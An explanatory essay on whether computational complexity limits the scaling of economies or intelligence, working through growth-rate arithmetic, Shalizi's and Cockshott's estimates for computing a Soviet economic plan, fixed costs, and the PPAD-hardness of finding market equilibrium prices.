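# Do complexity arguments show that economies or intelligence cannot be scaled?

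## What is a complexity argument against scaling?

A complexity argument against scaling is an argument that a system cannot usefully grow, because the resources it needs rise too fast with its size. Scaling here means making a system larger, by adding goods, people, agents or computing power, in the hope of getting more out of it. Critics have aimed arguments of this kind at central planning, at economic theories in which people calculate their best course of action, and more recently at the prospect of very capable AI. The arguments share a skeleton:

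1. A task has a size, n: the number of goods to price, say, or of cities to visit.
2. The cost of doing the task grows as some function of n.
3. Resources are limited.
4. So beyond some size, growth stops or stops paying.

Rust (1997), in *Dealing with the Complexity of Economic Calculations*, sets out a version of this argument and then replies to it. The task is to find prices at which supply equals demand for every good at once. Its size, d, is the number of goods, which Rust puts at no less than 100,000 and more probably several hundred million. In the worst case, the number of steps needed to find those prices to within an error ε grows like (1/ε)^d. With ε at 0.1, every added good multiplies the work by ten, and for 100,000 goods the number of steps has about 100,000 digits. Rust replies that the formula alone does not settle whether anyone can solve a given problem. The answer depends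 on the speed of the machine, the time available, the error people will tolerate and how closely the problem resembles the worst case, all of which are empirical matters.

Economies and minds come up in the same debate because many writers describe both as information processors made of many parts. Rust groups economies, brains and immune systems together because each has many units working at once with no central direction, and each handles problems that look far too large for it. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky described a mind as a society of small agents, each mindless by itself. If the information-processor description holds, a theorem about how much calculation a task requires applies to all such systems, whether neurons, firms or chips do the calculating. But the description is loose. Rust suspects that decentralised systems compute efficiently, but admits to having neither a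 precise mathematical definition of "decentralised" nor a proof.

### How cost grows with size

Computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much work problems require, counts the steps a method takes as a function of n and ignores how long each step lasts. Growth is linear when the number of steps rises in proportion to n, so reading a list twice as long takes twice as many steps. Sorting a list by comparing its entries takes on the order of n log n steps, which is slightly worse than linear. The school method of multiplying two n-digit numbers is quadratic, n², because every digit of one number is multiplied by every digit of the other, so doubling the length quadruples the work. All of these are polynomial, meaning the number of steps stays below some fixed power of n. Under exponential growth, the number of steps multiplies each time n increases by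 one. A search through all combinations of n yes-or-no choices has 2ⁿ cases to try, so one more choice doubles the work.

The difference shows up at small sizes. Poole's *Understanding Time Complexity* gives figures from Garey and Johnson's 1979 textbook, which assume that each step takes a millionth of a second. A quadratic method handles 60 items in 0.0036 seconds, and one whose running time grows as n⁵ takes 13 minutes. A 2ⁿ method needs one second for 20 items, 12.7 days for 40 and 366 centuries for 60.

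Theorists therefore mainly distinguish between polynomial methods, which they call efficient, and exponential ones. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, compares the difference to that between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book. The distinction hardly depends on the type of machine or on how the problem is written down. Aaronson grants that it can mislead. An exponential method taking 1.00000001ⁿ steps would be faster than a polynomial one taking n^10000 steps on any problem likely to arise in practice, and some growth rates fall between polynomial and exponential. Theorists keep the distinction because polynomial methods have so often proved usable in practice and exponential ones useless.

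A problem that can be solved in polynomial time can still take too long in practice. Linear programming finds the best plan when the goal and all the limits are weighted sums of the quantities chosen. *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012) considers methods that are guaranteed to solve a linear program of size n in roughly n^3.5 steps, so a problem a thousand times larger may take about 30 billion times as long. This growth is the core of the essay's case against computing a plan for the Soviet economy.

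### What a thousandfold increase in computing power buys

How much a faster machine helps also depends on the growth rate. If the number of steps needed to solve a problem of size n grows as nᵏ, multiplying computing power by F multiplies the largest solvable size by the k-th root of F. If it grows as 2ⁿ, the same increase in power only adds log₂F to the largest solvable size, because the new limit m satisfies 2^m = F × 2ⁿ, where n is the old limit. For F = 1,000, the gain is about 9.97 units, whether the old limit was 20 or 20 million.

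| Cost grows as | What 1,000 times the power buys | New limit, if the old one was 1,000 items | Extra cost of going from 1,000 items to 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | a problem 1,000 times larger | 1,000,000 | 1,000 times |
| n log n | roughly 450 to 640 times larger | about 525,000 | about 2,000 times |
| n² | about 32 times larger | about 31,600 | 1 million times |
| n³ | 10 times larger | 10,000 | 1 billion times |
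| n^3.5 | about 7 times larger | about 7,200 | about 30 billion times |
| n⁵ | about 4 times larger | about 4,000 | 1 million billion times |
| 2ⁿ | about 10 extra units | about 1,010 | a factor some 300,000 digits long |

The n log n row gives a range because the gain depends on the starting limit. The figures in Adelphi University's *Growth Rates* work out to a gain of about 450-fold from a limit of 140 items and about 640-fold from a limit of 62,746. Chalmers' *Faster Computer, or Faster Algorithm?* illustrates the bottom row with a 2ⁿ program that can handle problems up to size 13 in the time allowed. A machine ten times faster can handle size 16, and one ten times faster again can handle size 19.

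The row a task belongs in therefore matters far more than the size of the computer. A complexity argument is mostly a claim about which row that is. The arithmetic that follows is easy, but the evidence for the claim is often the weak part of the argument.

### Hard problems and typical problems

Nobody knows which row of the table a large family of tasks belongs in. Filling in a Sudoku can take an evening, but checking a completed one takes seconds. Computer scientists call a problem like this NP, meaning that a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. The usual example is the travelling salesperson problem, which is to find the shortest tour through a set of cities. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method that solves every case of an NP-hard problem, and such a method for any one of them would let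 us solve every problem in NP in polynomial time.

Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP question, where P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) treated the question as open on 28 November 2026 and added that a proof of P = NP might not provide a method fast enough to use. *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that on 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. The proofs show that computing the permanent, a quantity calculated from an n-by-n grid of numbers, takes more than polynomially many additions and multiplications, but the minimum they establish is well short of exponential. A proof of P ≠ NP could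 leave the same gap, because it would show only that the time needed to solve NP-hard problems outgrows every polynomial, which is weaker than the claim in the bottom row of the table.

NP-hardness is also a statement about the worst case, the instance at each size that takes the most computation. A typical instance can take far less. Rust explains worst-case bounds by imagining an adversary who picks the hardest problem from a permitted set. If the set is smaller, the bound may fall sharply. The simplex method, a standard way of solving linear programs, shows how far the worst case can be from practice. In 1972 Klee and Minty constructed problems that force the method to visit nearly every corner of the region of possible plans, and the number of corners grows exponentially. On most practical problems it visits a tiny share of them and finishes sooner than rival methods with better worst-case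 guarantees. Rust also cites a calculation by Paskov and Traub, who valued mortgage securities by averaging over 360 monthly payments. If the number of evaluations grew as (1/ε)^360, an error of 0.1 would require 10^360 of them. Paskov and Traub got accurate values from as few as 50,000.

Problems also become easier when a near-best answer is good enough. According to the essay *Complexity no Bar to AI*, people have solved travelling salesperson problems of up to 85,900 cities exactly, and by 2007 had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible. Still, typical cases are not always easy. Much of the encryption on the internet has relied on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, and it would be useless if only a few unusual numbers were hard to factor.

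Growth rates also leave out constant factors, the multipliers on running time that do not depend on the size of the problem, such as the speed of the hardware. The blog post *galactic algorithms* (2010) describes methods that have good growth rates but constants so large that nobody can use them, including the polynomial-time tests that follow from a theorem of Neil Robertson and Paul Seymour about networks. Careful code and specialised chips, meanwhile, can speed up a calculation by several orders of magnitude without changing its growth rate. Two systems can therefore face the same growth rate and still differ greatly in what they get done, which is a standard reply to the claim that AI must stall where people do.

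### One curve, read from two sides

If the computation a problem needs rises steeply with its size, then the size that can be solved rises slowly with computation. If a problem of size n takes n² operations, a budget of C operations solves a problem of size √C, and doubling the size takes four times as many operations. If it takes 2ⁿ operations, the budget solves a problem of size log₂C, and each doubling of the budget adds one unit of size. Much disagreement comes from what people hold fixed. *Complexity no Bar to AI* criticizes the writer Ramez Naam on this point, because he kept the computing budget for each step constant and found that progress faded. If the budget grows, the same curve shows progress continuing but requiring increasing amounts of computation.

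Neither reading accounts for the value of the output, because complexity theory measures size in cities, digits or goods, not the value of one more. Trimming the last 1 or 2 per cent of waste from a shipping company's routes is a tiny improvement by the standards of the routing problem, but a very good result for a company whose profit margin is only a few per cent of revenue. Economists have disagreed about how much such shortfalls matter. Herbert Simon argued that firms settle for "good enough" because they cannot calculate the best plan, and he thought the shortfall mattered a great deal. By Simon's account, Milton Friedman thought it hardly mattered.

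### Four things called complexity

So far, complexity has meant computing time, the number of steps a calculation takes once the data are available. People also use the word for at least three other obstacles, and removing one obstacle may not remove the others.

Communication is the messaging required between the parts of a system. A little communication can greatly reduce computing time, as in a problem that Tsitsiklis and Athans analysed in 1985 and Rust retells. Two agents each receive a private signal and need a rule for acting on it, and the pair of rules should minimise expected loss. If the agents cannot share their signals, finding the best pair of rules is NP-hard. If both signals reach one place, the work is at most the number of possible signal pairs times the number of possible action pairs, which is polynomial.

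Dispersed knowledge poses a different problem. Friedrich Hayek, one of the best-known critics of central planning, said in his 1974 Nobel lecture that modern computers should make it easy to derive predictions once all the particular facts were in, but that the real difficulty was ascertaining those facts. A faster processor does not by itself give a planner access to what a foreman in another city knows about a worn machine.

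Instability concerns how the parts of a system react to one another over time. When each market adjusts its own price, prices may settle, or each correction may upset another market. One proof of convergence that Rust describes works only if a rise in the price of any good raises demand for the others. Instability can arise even in a system small enough to work out by hand. It is closer to what Aaronson calls the "other" complexity theory, the study of complex systems such as cellular automata, which shares little with computational complexity theory except the name.

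### Impossible, diminishing or slow

Complexity arguments also differ in what they conclude, and the conclusion is not always stated. The strongest is that scaling is impossible because the task needs more resources than could ever exist. With exponential growth, a task reaches that point quickly. Princeton's *Intractability* says that if every electron in the universe were a supercomputer running for the life of the universe, together they would complete only a tiny fraction of a job of 1,000! steps (1 × 2 × 3 and so on up to 1,000), the number of ways to order 1,000 items. But that figure applies only to brute-force search. To show that the task itself is infeasible, one has to show that no better method exists and that no rough answer would do.

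A weaker conclusion is that returns diminish, meaning that each further unit of input adds less output than the one before but still adds some. Every row after the first in the table implies diminishing returns if we measure output by problem size. Growth can still continue as long as someone finds the next unit worth its price. It would be self-defeating only if more input reduced output, which economists call negative returns.

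How slowly a system scales over time depends on how fast its inputs grow. Rust quotes an official American figure from 1993 that microprocessor performance was quadrupling every three years. While that pace lasts, the largest feasible problem size, n, doubles every three years if the computation required grows as n², but increases by only two units if it grows as 2ⁿ. Whether two units in three years is a limit depends on when someone needs the answer. The computer scientists Lipton and Regan, whom *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes, give the example of a forecast of tomorrow's weather that takes a week to compute.

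## Could anyone compute a plan for a whole economy?

In 1939 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich found a general way to divide work among machines so that a factory produced as much as possible. He later proposed planning the Soviet economy with the same mathematics, which economists now call linear programming. The proposal is a good test of the complexity argument because we can write down the goal, the constraints and the amount of calculation required.

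### Planning as a linear program

The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2012), in *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer*, writes the planner's problem as choosing the outputs y that maximize v·y, subject to Cy ≤ x. Here y lists how much of each good to make, v lists what a unit of each good is worth, x lists the available resources, and the table C records how much of each resource a unit of each good uses.

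Take a workshop that makes coats and blankets:

| | Wool (kg) | Labour (hours) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One coat | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| One blanket | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| Available | 100 | 75 | |

With c coats and b blankets, the planner wants to maximise 8c + 6b while keeping 2c + 4b within 100 and 3c + b within 75. If the workshop makes only coats, it runs out of labour at 25 coats, worth 200. If it makes only blankets, it runs out of wool at 25 blankets, worth 150. The best plan is 20 coats and 15 blankets, which uses up both resources and is worth 250.

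The solution also gives a shadow price for each resource, the amount by which the best achievable value rises when one more unit is available. With 101 kg of wool, the best plan is 19.9 coats and 15.3 blankets, worth 251, so the shadow price of wool is 1. An extra hour of labour instead raises the value to 252, so the shadow price of labour is 2. Kantorovich called these numbers "objectively determined valuations".

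Shadow prices matter most when there is more than one way to make something. Suppose an engineer proposes a coat that takes 3 kg of wool and 2 hours of labour. At the shadow prices above, its inputs cost 7, against 8 for the old coat, so the new method is worth adopting. If wool were priced at 2 and labour at 1, the old method would cost 7 and the new one 8. Which method is better depends on how scarce wool and labour are in the rest of the economy, and the planner learns that only by solving the whole problem.

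The example takes the values 8 and 6 as given, along with accurate figures for stocks and methods. Getting this information for a real economy is a separate problem from calculating the plan.

### The thousand-year estimate

Planning the production of two goods takes a few minutes with a pencil. Shalizi's *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* examines how long the same calculation would take for the whole Soviet economy. It uses a figure from the economist Alec Nove, who put the number of distinct products in the USSR in 1983 at 12 million, counting particular types of ball bearing and designs of cloth separately. Nearly 50,000 industrial establishments made them.

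For the cost, Shalizi uses interior-point methods, which move through the inside of the region of possible plans instead of stepping from corner to corner. In 2012 they had the best guarantees. The number of arithmetic steps is proportional to

(m + n)^(3/2) × n² × log(1/ε),

where n is the number of quantities to choose, m the number of limits, and ε how far from the optimum the planner will allow the answer to be. If the limits multiply in step with the goods, this grows as n^3.5, which is where the factor of 30 billion for a thousandfold larger problem comes from.

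A planner needs a separate variable for each good in each place, because a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow until a train carries it there. Goods that spoil, or that people need on a certain date, also need a variable for each period. In 2012, a good commercial program could solve a problem with 12 or 13 million variables on a desktop computer in a few minutes, which is enough to plan only the national totals for 12 million products. Dividing the country into a thousand locations, a number Shalizi calls very conservative, raises the number of variables to 12 billion. If 12 million variables take one second, which was a generous assumption in 2012, 12 billion take about 30 billion seconds, or roughly a thousand years. Finishing in a year would require a computer a thousand times faster. If place and time together multiply the variables by a million, the work rises by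 a factor of 10^21, and computers that double in speed every 18 months would take about a century to offset that increase.

On the same assumptions, planning the thousand places separately would take only a thousand seconds. Almost all of the thousand years comes from treating them as one problem. But Shalizi finds that an economy does not divide neatly into independent problems, since every industry draws on the same supply of labour, if on nothing else. A planner could ignore some of the connections, but each piece would then behave much like a firm, and the mismatches between pieces would look like the disorder that planning was supposed to remove. If the pieces traded with one another, which needs far less computation according to a result by Rob Axtell, the outcome would be a market. Calculating only the shadow prices and leaving firms to choose quantities would not save time, because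 the known methods for finding the prices take as long as those for finding the plan.

In a reply to critics, Shalizi describes the difficulties of planning as "about scale, not principle", and does not conclude that planning is impossible. As computing power grows, Shalizi expects planners to be able to handle a wider range of problems. *Planned Economies* (2021), a set of notes that Shalizi updated in 2025, distinguishes planning a whole economy from planning within one, which every firm does and which roads and power grids require. In every version of the planning problem that Shalizi knows, the amount of calculation grows faster than the number of variables. That suggests a natural size beyond which planning stops being worthwhile, but Shalizi is only "tempted" by the inference, because it leaves out the benefits of planning on a larger scale.

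Estimates from the Soviet period were much gloomier. In *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning*, the computer scientist Paul Cockshott cites Nove, who quoted a Soviet economist as saying that the whole population of the world would need millions of years to solve the equations for the plan of Ukraine alone. Another estimate comes from *Red Plenty*, Francis Spufford's novel about Soviet economists. The computer scientist Viktor Glushkov wanted a central computer to run the economy without money, and a critic of his in the novel calculates that the best machine available would take a hundred million years to solve for an economy with 50 million variables and 5 million constraints. Neither estimate is good evidence, since one is a third-hand remark and the other comes from fiction, but they show how quickly such estimates become outdated. By Shalizi's yardstick,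 in which a program with 12 million variables takes one second and the time grows as n^3.5, the 50-million-variable program would take about two and a half minutes.

### Most of the table is zeros

Advocates of planning have a serious answer to the thousand-year estimate. Cockshott published an early version of this answer in 1990. A complete table of the Soviet economy, with a row and a column for each product, would have more than 100 trillion entries. Storing it would take about 10^15 bytes, which would have cost more than 100 billion dollars in 1990. But nearly all the entries would be zero, because a typical product needs hundreds of direct inputs, not millions. Storing only the inputs that each product uses reduces both the memory and the arithmetic by several orders of magnitude.

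Cockshott starts from a target for each product and a stock of each input, and shares out the stocks by repeated adjustment:

1. Divide the stocks at random among the industries that use them.
2. In each industry, find the input that limits production, and move whatever the industry cannot use into a common reserve.
3. Score each product by how close its output comes to the target, with a heavy penalty for falling short and a small bonus for exceeding it.
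4. Give the reserve to the industries with the worst scores, then take resources from those with above-average scores and share these out too.
5. Repeat step 4 until the scores hardly improve.

For n products, each round takes roughly n times the average number of inputs in steps, plus the steps needed to sort the products by score. The total is of order n log n, provided the number of rounds does not grow with n. For a million products with about 100 inputs each, Cockshott estimates between 10 billion and 100 billion steps, which would have taken the fastest machines of the day seconds. In a test, a computer that performed fewer than a million operations a second balanced a made-up economy of 3,705 industries in just over 320 seconds. Across runs with 30 to 3,750 industries, the time rose roughly in proportion to the number of industries, and the number of rounds barely changed.

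If that pattern held up to Shalizi's 12 billion variables, computing the plan would take about 10^15 operations. One modern graphics processor performing ten trillion operations a second would finish in less than two minutes, if its memory could supply data fast enough.

Shalizi replies that Cockshott has solved a different and much easier problem. In Shalizi's reading, the method takes a list of desired outputs and adds up the inputs they require by solving linear equations. Mathematicians have had fast ways to do that for tables that are mostly zeros since Jacobi, Gauss and Seidel in the nineteenth century. This calculation is at best one step in making a plan, and it would have to be repeated many times. The hard part of planning is deciding what to produce and by which method, and Cockshott's program has only one method per product. Cockshott concedes this in a footnote and mentions work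 on the general case. According to Shalizi, Cockshott states the full optimisation problem in some later papers but does not work out how much harder it is.

The criticism is right about methods of production. In the workshop example, Cockshott's program could not have included the second type of coat. On the other points, the criticism seems a little harsh. The program does work with limited stocks, and when they cannot cover every target it works out which ones to miss. It also handles some of the coupling that worried Shalizi, because steel given to one industry comes out of a common reserve and is no longer available to others. The tests cannot show whether the number of rounds stays low in a real economy, because they used fewer than 4,000 randomly generated industries and left out transport.

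The two also disagree about what a planner gains by accepting a plan that is good but not the best. In Shalizi's formula, the tolerance ε appears only inside a logarithm, so relaxing it from one part in ten thousand to one part in a hundred only halves the work, a small saving compared with a factor of 30 billion. Shalizi suspects that looking for any plan above some threshold would be no easier, because a planner could keep raising the threshold until the plan was nearly optimal. This reasoning holds for interior-point methods, but not for every other kind of method.

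### Cheaper rounds on graphics processors

First-order methods, such as Google's solver PDLP, apply the quick rounds of Cockshott's approach to the full linear program, including the choice between methods of production. The computer keeps a tentative plan and tentative shadow prices. In each round it raises the price of any resource the plan overuses, lowers the price of any the plan leaves idle, and shifts production towards goods worth more than their inputs at the new prices. Most of the computation is multiplying the table by a list of numbers, so the work per round grows only with the number of non-zero entries in the table. Graphics processors can do thousands of the individual multiplications at once.

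First-order methods remove part of an obstacle that Shalizi saw in 2012. He knew of no easy way to spread a linear program over many processors unless the table fell into weakly connected blocks, a property that Herbert Simon called near-decomposability. Finding such blocks is itself a hard computational problem. First-order methods do not need the blocks, although the processors still have to exchange results after every round.

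Their weakness is the number of rounds, which depends heavily on the particular problem and on the accuracy required. In the simplest versions it grows in proportion to 1/ε. That is a poor guarantee for anyone who wants an exact optimum, but it means that relaxing the tolerance from one part in ten thousand to one in a hundred can cut the work a hundredfold instead of halving it. A planner whose data are wrong by several per cent would lose little by accepting the looser tolerance.

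Solvers of this kind have handled problems with billions of non-zero entries. A plan with 12 billion variables and 100 inputs for each would have more than a trillion of them.

### What "strongly polynomial" changes

On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News on Linear Programming*, reports it as one of two major results on the subject from that day. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*, describes a 58-page paper that answers the ninth problem on Stephen Smale's list of great open problems in mathematics, with its key claims checked by computer.

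Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that mathematicians could already solve linear programs in weakly polynomial time, thanks to Khachiyan's work on the ellipsoid method. The maximum number of operations for such a method depends on the number of variables, limits and digits in the table. If a coat takes 2.0413 kg of wool instead of 2, each multiplication takes longer, and the method may also need more multiplications. Extra digits still slow down each operation in a strongly polynomial method, but the maximum number of operations depends only on the number of variables and limits.

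Mathematicians had been making progress on this for years. *A strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programs with at most two nonzero* (2024) covers tables with a far larger share of zeros than any economy's. In *Circuit Diameter of Polyhedra is Strongly Polynomial*, Natura (2026) proved that a short route to the best plan always exists if the route may cut across the region of possible plans. Natura noted that a method for finding the steps of such a route would settle the general question.

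The result limits how many operations a planner needs, however awkward the numbers in the problem, and it guarantees the exact optimum instead of an answer within ε of it. But in Shalizi's formula, ε adds little to the computing time. Most of the time comes from the power of n, and "strongly polynomial" allows any fixed power. A method that took n^10 steps would qualify, but it would be hopeless for 12 million products. The result also doesn't remove the thousandfold increase from adding locations. Recht (2026) complains in *Galactus the Devourer* that complexity theorists tend to lose sight of the practical problem they started with, and here that problem is whether a planner can finish the plan before the year it is meant for.

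The other result that day also concerns the simplex method's worst case. OpenAI disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a reasonably short path along the edges joins any two corners of the region of possible plans. So the simplex method cannot run in polynomial time if it only moves from corner to corner. But the proof's smallest counterexample has 10^(10^19) dimensions, and Huiberts points out that real simplex programs use many tricks that take them off the corners.

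The power of n has also fallen, for other reasons. In 2012 Shalizi saw no sign of methods much better than cubic. In 2019 Michael Cohen, Yin Tat Lee and Zhao Song showed how to solve a linear program with a full table in about the time it takes to multiply two tables of that size, which then meant an exponent of about 2.4. According to Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), OpenAI lowered the exponent for matrix multiplication to 2.25 in October 2026, and soon afterwards proved that no method using only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division can do better. That lower bound applies to full tables, so it does not limit a planner whose table is almost empty.

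### Redoing the estimate

Shalizi's estimate of a thousand years wrongly combines the speed of real software, which handled 12 million variables in a few minutes, with an exponent of 3.5 taken from a worst-case guarantee. If the guarantee described the software's actual running time, 12 million variables would take about 6 × 10^24 steps, and a desktop performing 100 billion steps a second would need nearly two million years. The software evidently exploited structure in its problems, mainly the zeros, that the formula ignores. It might lose some of that advantage on larger problems, but there is no particular reason to expect its running time to grow as fast as n^3.5.

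The table below shows the estimate for several growth rates, still using Shalizi's assumption of one second for 12 million variables. That assumption allowed for about a decade of improvement in computer speed, so it is a reasonable rough figure for 2026.

| Time grows as | 12 billion variables (1,000 places) | 12 trillion variables (1,000 places, 1,000 dates) |
|---|---|---|
| n | 17 minutes | 12 days |
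| n log n | 24 minutes | 21 days |
| n² | 12 days | 32,000 years |
| n^2.25 | 65 days | 1 million years |
| n^3.5 | 1,000 years | 32 trillion years |

First-order methods belong near the top of the table if the number of rounds stays roughly constant as the problem grows, and lower down otherwise. The best theoretical methods for full tables belong in the n^2.25 row or slightly below it, but their constant factors may make them useless in practice.

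A bigger machine helps with some rows of the table much more than others. The fastest supercomputers perform over 10^18 operations a second, roughly a million times as many as a desktop. If the work could be split perfectly among their processors, the thousand years would shrink to about nine hours. Interior-point methods are hard to split this way, so the actual time would be much longer. With dates included, the bottom row would still take about 32 million years, and the n² row would take 12 days.

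So the thousand-year estimate depends on one assumed growth rate, which is probably wrong. The case for the upper rows is stronger than it was in 2012, but it still rests on Cockshott's invented economies and on commercial problems much smaller than a national plan. Running the computation on a realistic table, with transport and alternative production methods included, would do more to answer the question than another theorem.

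### Fixed costs

All of these figures assume that the problem is linear, meaning that the ten-thousandth coat takes exactly as much wool and labour as the first. Much of production is not linear. An aircraft flying from Moscow to Novosibirsk burns most of its fuel whether it is full or empty, and a steel mill costs a great deal before it makes any steel.

Suppose the workshop has to spend 30 hours setting up a loom before it can make any blankets. If it skips blankets, it can make 25 coats, worth 200. If it sets up the loom, it has 45 hours left, and the best it can do is 8 coats and 21 blankets, worth 190. The best plan now includes no blankets instead of 15.

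Both of those plans are possible, but the plan halfway between them is not. It calls for 16.5 coats and 10.5 blankets, which take 60 hours to make, and the loom still takes the full 30 hours, but only 75 hours are available. Mathematicians call a problem convex if every mixture of two possible plans is also possible. Linear programs always have this property, which lets a computer improve a plan in small steps without getting stuck. Without convexity, a plan can be better than every plan close to it and still be far from the best, and the planner has to decide whether each loom, mill and air route should exist. If each of Nove's 50,000 establishments could be open or closed, there would be 2^50,000 combinations, a number with about 15,000 digits.

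No known method is guaranteed to solve all such problems quickly, because some are NP-hard. Individual cases can still be manageable, as with the travelling salesperson problem. Radar Digital's *GPT-6.2 Astra solves mathematical optimization challenges* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model took between 11 and 34 minutes to prove that solutions to three open problems were optimal. The problems come from MIPLIB, a standard collection of test problems with whole-number choices. Conventional software had found one of the solutions in 2019 after 11 hours, but nobody had been able to prove that it was the best. Shalizi allows that the fixed costs in a real economy might all be of a benign kind, but sees no reason to expect it.

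Markets have the same trouble with setup costs. At the workshop's original shadow prices, the inputs for a blanket cost 6 and the blanket is worth 6, so no number of blankets would cover the cost of setting up the loom. A private firm that expected to sell 15 blankets would have to charge 10 for each to cover that cost. Competition tends to push the price back towards 6, so the firm survives only if something keeps competitors out. This is why industries with large fixed costs often end up with one or a few sellers, and the firms that remain can depend on who built first. The textbook proofs that competitive markets use resources efficiently assume there are no such costs, much as Kantorovich's linear program does.

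## If prices are so hard to compute, how do markets find them?

Market economies set millions of prices every day without a central computer. Economists usually use general equilibrium theory to explain what those prices do. In its basic model, each trader starts with some goods, sells them at the going prices and spends the income on the affordable bundle they like best. Prices are in equilibrium when these choices make supply equal demand for every good.

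In 1954 Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu proved that such prices exist under fairly mild conditions. But as *Settling the Complexity of Arrow-Debreu Equilibria in Markets with Additively Separable Utilities* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2009) points out, the 1954 proof gives no fast way to find them. It relies on a fixed-point theorem. A rule could take any list of prices, raise the price of each good in short supply and lower the price of each good in surplus. The theorem guarantees that such a rule leaves at least one list unchanged, but it doesn't identify which one.

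### A search that must succeed

Goldberg (2011), in *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria*, compares this kind of search to exploring a maze with a single entrance to find either a dead end or a fork. The maze must contain one or the other, because a path that never forks has to stop somewhere. In a small maze, the explorer can find it by walking. In the hard version, the maze has 2ⁿ squares, and the explorer has no map, only a short program that reports the walls around any one square. Each check is quick, but the path may pass through a large share of the squares. If n is 100, an explorer checking a billion squares a second could need about 40 trillion years.

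PPAD is, roughly, the class of problems that reduce to following a path like this one. A PPAD-complete problem is as hard as any in the class. Finding equilibrium prices belongs to PPAD because you can prove that such prices exist by following a path. You divide the range of possible prices into small cells, enter at the edge, and move from cell to cell until you reach one where no price needs much correction. The economist Herbert Scarf turned this into a working algorithm. But the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of goods, as the work does in Rust's worst case.

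Nobody has proved that PPAD-complete problems take exponential time, and they are probably not NP-hard. NP-hardness proofs rely on the possibility that a puzzle has no solution, but PPAD-complete problems always have one. If one of them were NP-hard, unsolvable puzzles would have short proofs that they are unsolvable, which theorists find almost as hard to believe as P = NP. Goldberg accepts that PPAD-completeness is weaker evidence of difficulty than NP-hardness, partly because researchers had found only a handful of PPAD-complete problems by then, compared with thousands of NP-complete ones.

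### From games to prices

The first big hardness result concerned games. A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategy for each player such that nobody gains by changing theirs alone. Players may randomise, as in rock-paper-scissors, where each plays every move a third of the time. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and moves has such an equilibrium. *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* (Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, 2009) showed that finding one is PPAD-complete for three or more players, and Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng soon extended the result to two. The proof builds games whose equilibria perform arithmetic. With the right payoffs, one player's probability of choosing "go" must equal the product of two other players' probabilities. A large enough game can therefore imitate the program that describes the maze.

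Chen and colleagues then encoded games in markets. They began with a set of traders whose dealings keep every price between 1 and 2, so that a price of 1.3 can represent a probability of 0.3. They added smaller traders whose purchases balance only if those probabilities, once rescaled, form a Nash equilibrium of the chosen game. A fast way to find the prices would therefore also be a fast way to solve the game.

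The traders in these markets have ordinary-looking preferences. Each owns a few goods and wants a few, and the value of another unit of a good drops at most once. For example, a second coat might be worth as much as the first, but a third is worth less. If the value never drops, a computer can find the prices in polynomial time. *Spending is not Easier than Trading* (Chen and Teng, 2009) shows that the same contrast holds in Fisher markets, a simpler model in which buyers start with fixed sums of money and no goods.

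| What people want | Buyers bring fixed sums of money | Traders earn their income by selling goods |
|---|---|---|
| Every unit of a good is worth the same | polynomial | polynomial |
| Goods in fixed proportions, such as left and right shoes | polynomial | PPAD-hard |
| Further units are worth less beyond some amount | PPAD-complete | PPAD-complete |

In the easy markets, the set of equilibria is convex in some suitable sense, so a computer can approach an equilibrium in small steps, much as it does with a linear program. The middle row shows how much incomes matter. When buyers have fixed budgets, the equilibrium maximises a single quantity, the product of their utilities weighted by those budgets, but there is no such quantity when incomes depend on the prices.

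Fast methods also exist for markets in which a rise in the price of one good never lowers the demand for another. A limit on how much someone wants can break this condition. Suppose a buyer with 20 to spend wants at most two coats, buys those first, and spends the rest on blankets. If the price of a coat rises from 6 to 8, the money left for blankets falls from 8 to 4, so the buyer buys fewer blankets.

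Real markets never clear exactly, but finding prices that clear them only roughly can still be hard. In *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles*, Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues (2026) show that the problem remains PPAD-hard even if supply and demand may differ by up to almost a ninth for every good and all buyers have equal budgets. It becomes easy if buyers will accept a bundle at least half as good as the best they could afford. Whether it is still easy when they demand 99 per cent is an open question. Deligkas and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of markets, the problem is hard at some fixed shortfall from the best bundle if and only if an unproved conjecture about PPAD is true.

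### The laptop argument

In 2009 the blog post *The Tractability of Market Equilibria* quoted the computer scientist Kamal Jain: "If your laptop can't find it, neither can the market." The idea is that each trader follows some rule for making and accepting offers, so a computer can simulate the market by running all the rules together. If the traders always reached equilibrium quickly, the simulation would solve a PPAD-complete problem quickly, which most theorists believe is impossible.

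Having more processors than a laptop does not help an economy much. If the work grows as 2ⁿ, eight billion people working in perfect parallel can handle an n only 33 larger than one person can. The game theorist Ehud Kalai writes in a *Technical Perspective* on the Nash result that the hardness applies even to centrally coordinated players, and players who have to find the equilibrium on their own face a harder task.

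Still, the argument only excludes trading rules that reach equilibrium quickly in *every* market of the hard kinds. The blog post's stronger conclusion, that most real markets are inherently unstable for practical purposes, does not follow from a worst-case theorem. Most real markets may be easy cases, or they may function well enough without being in equilibrium.

### Prices that chase one another

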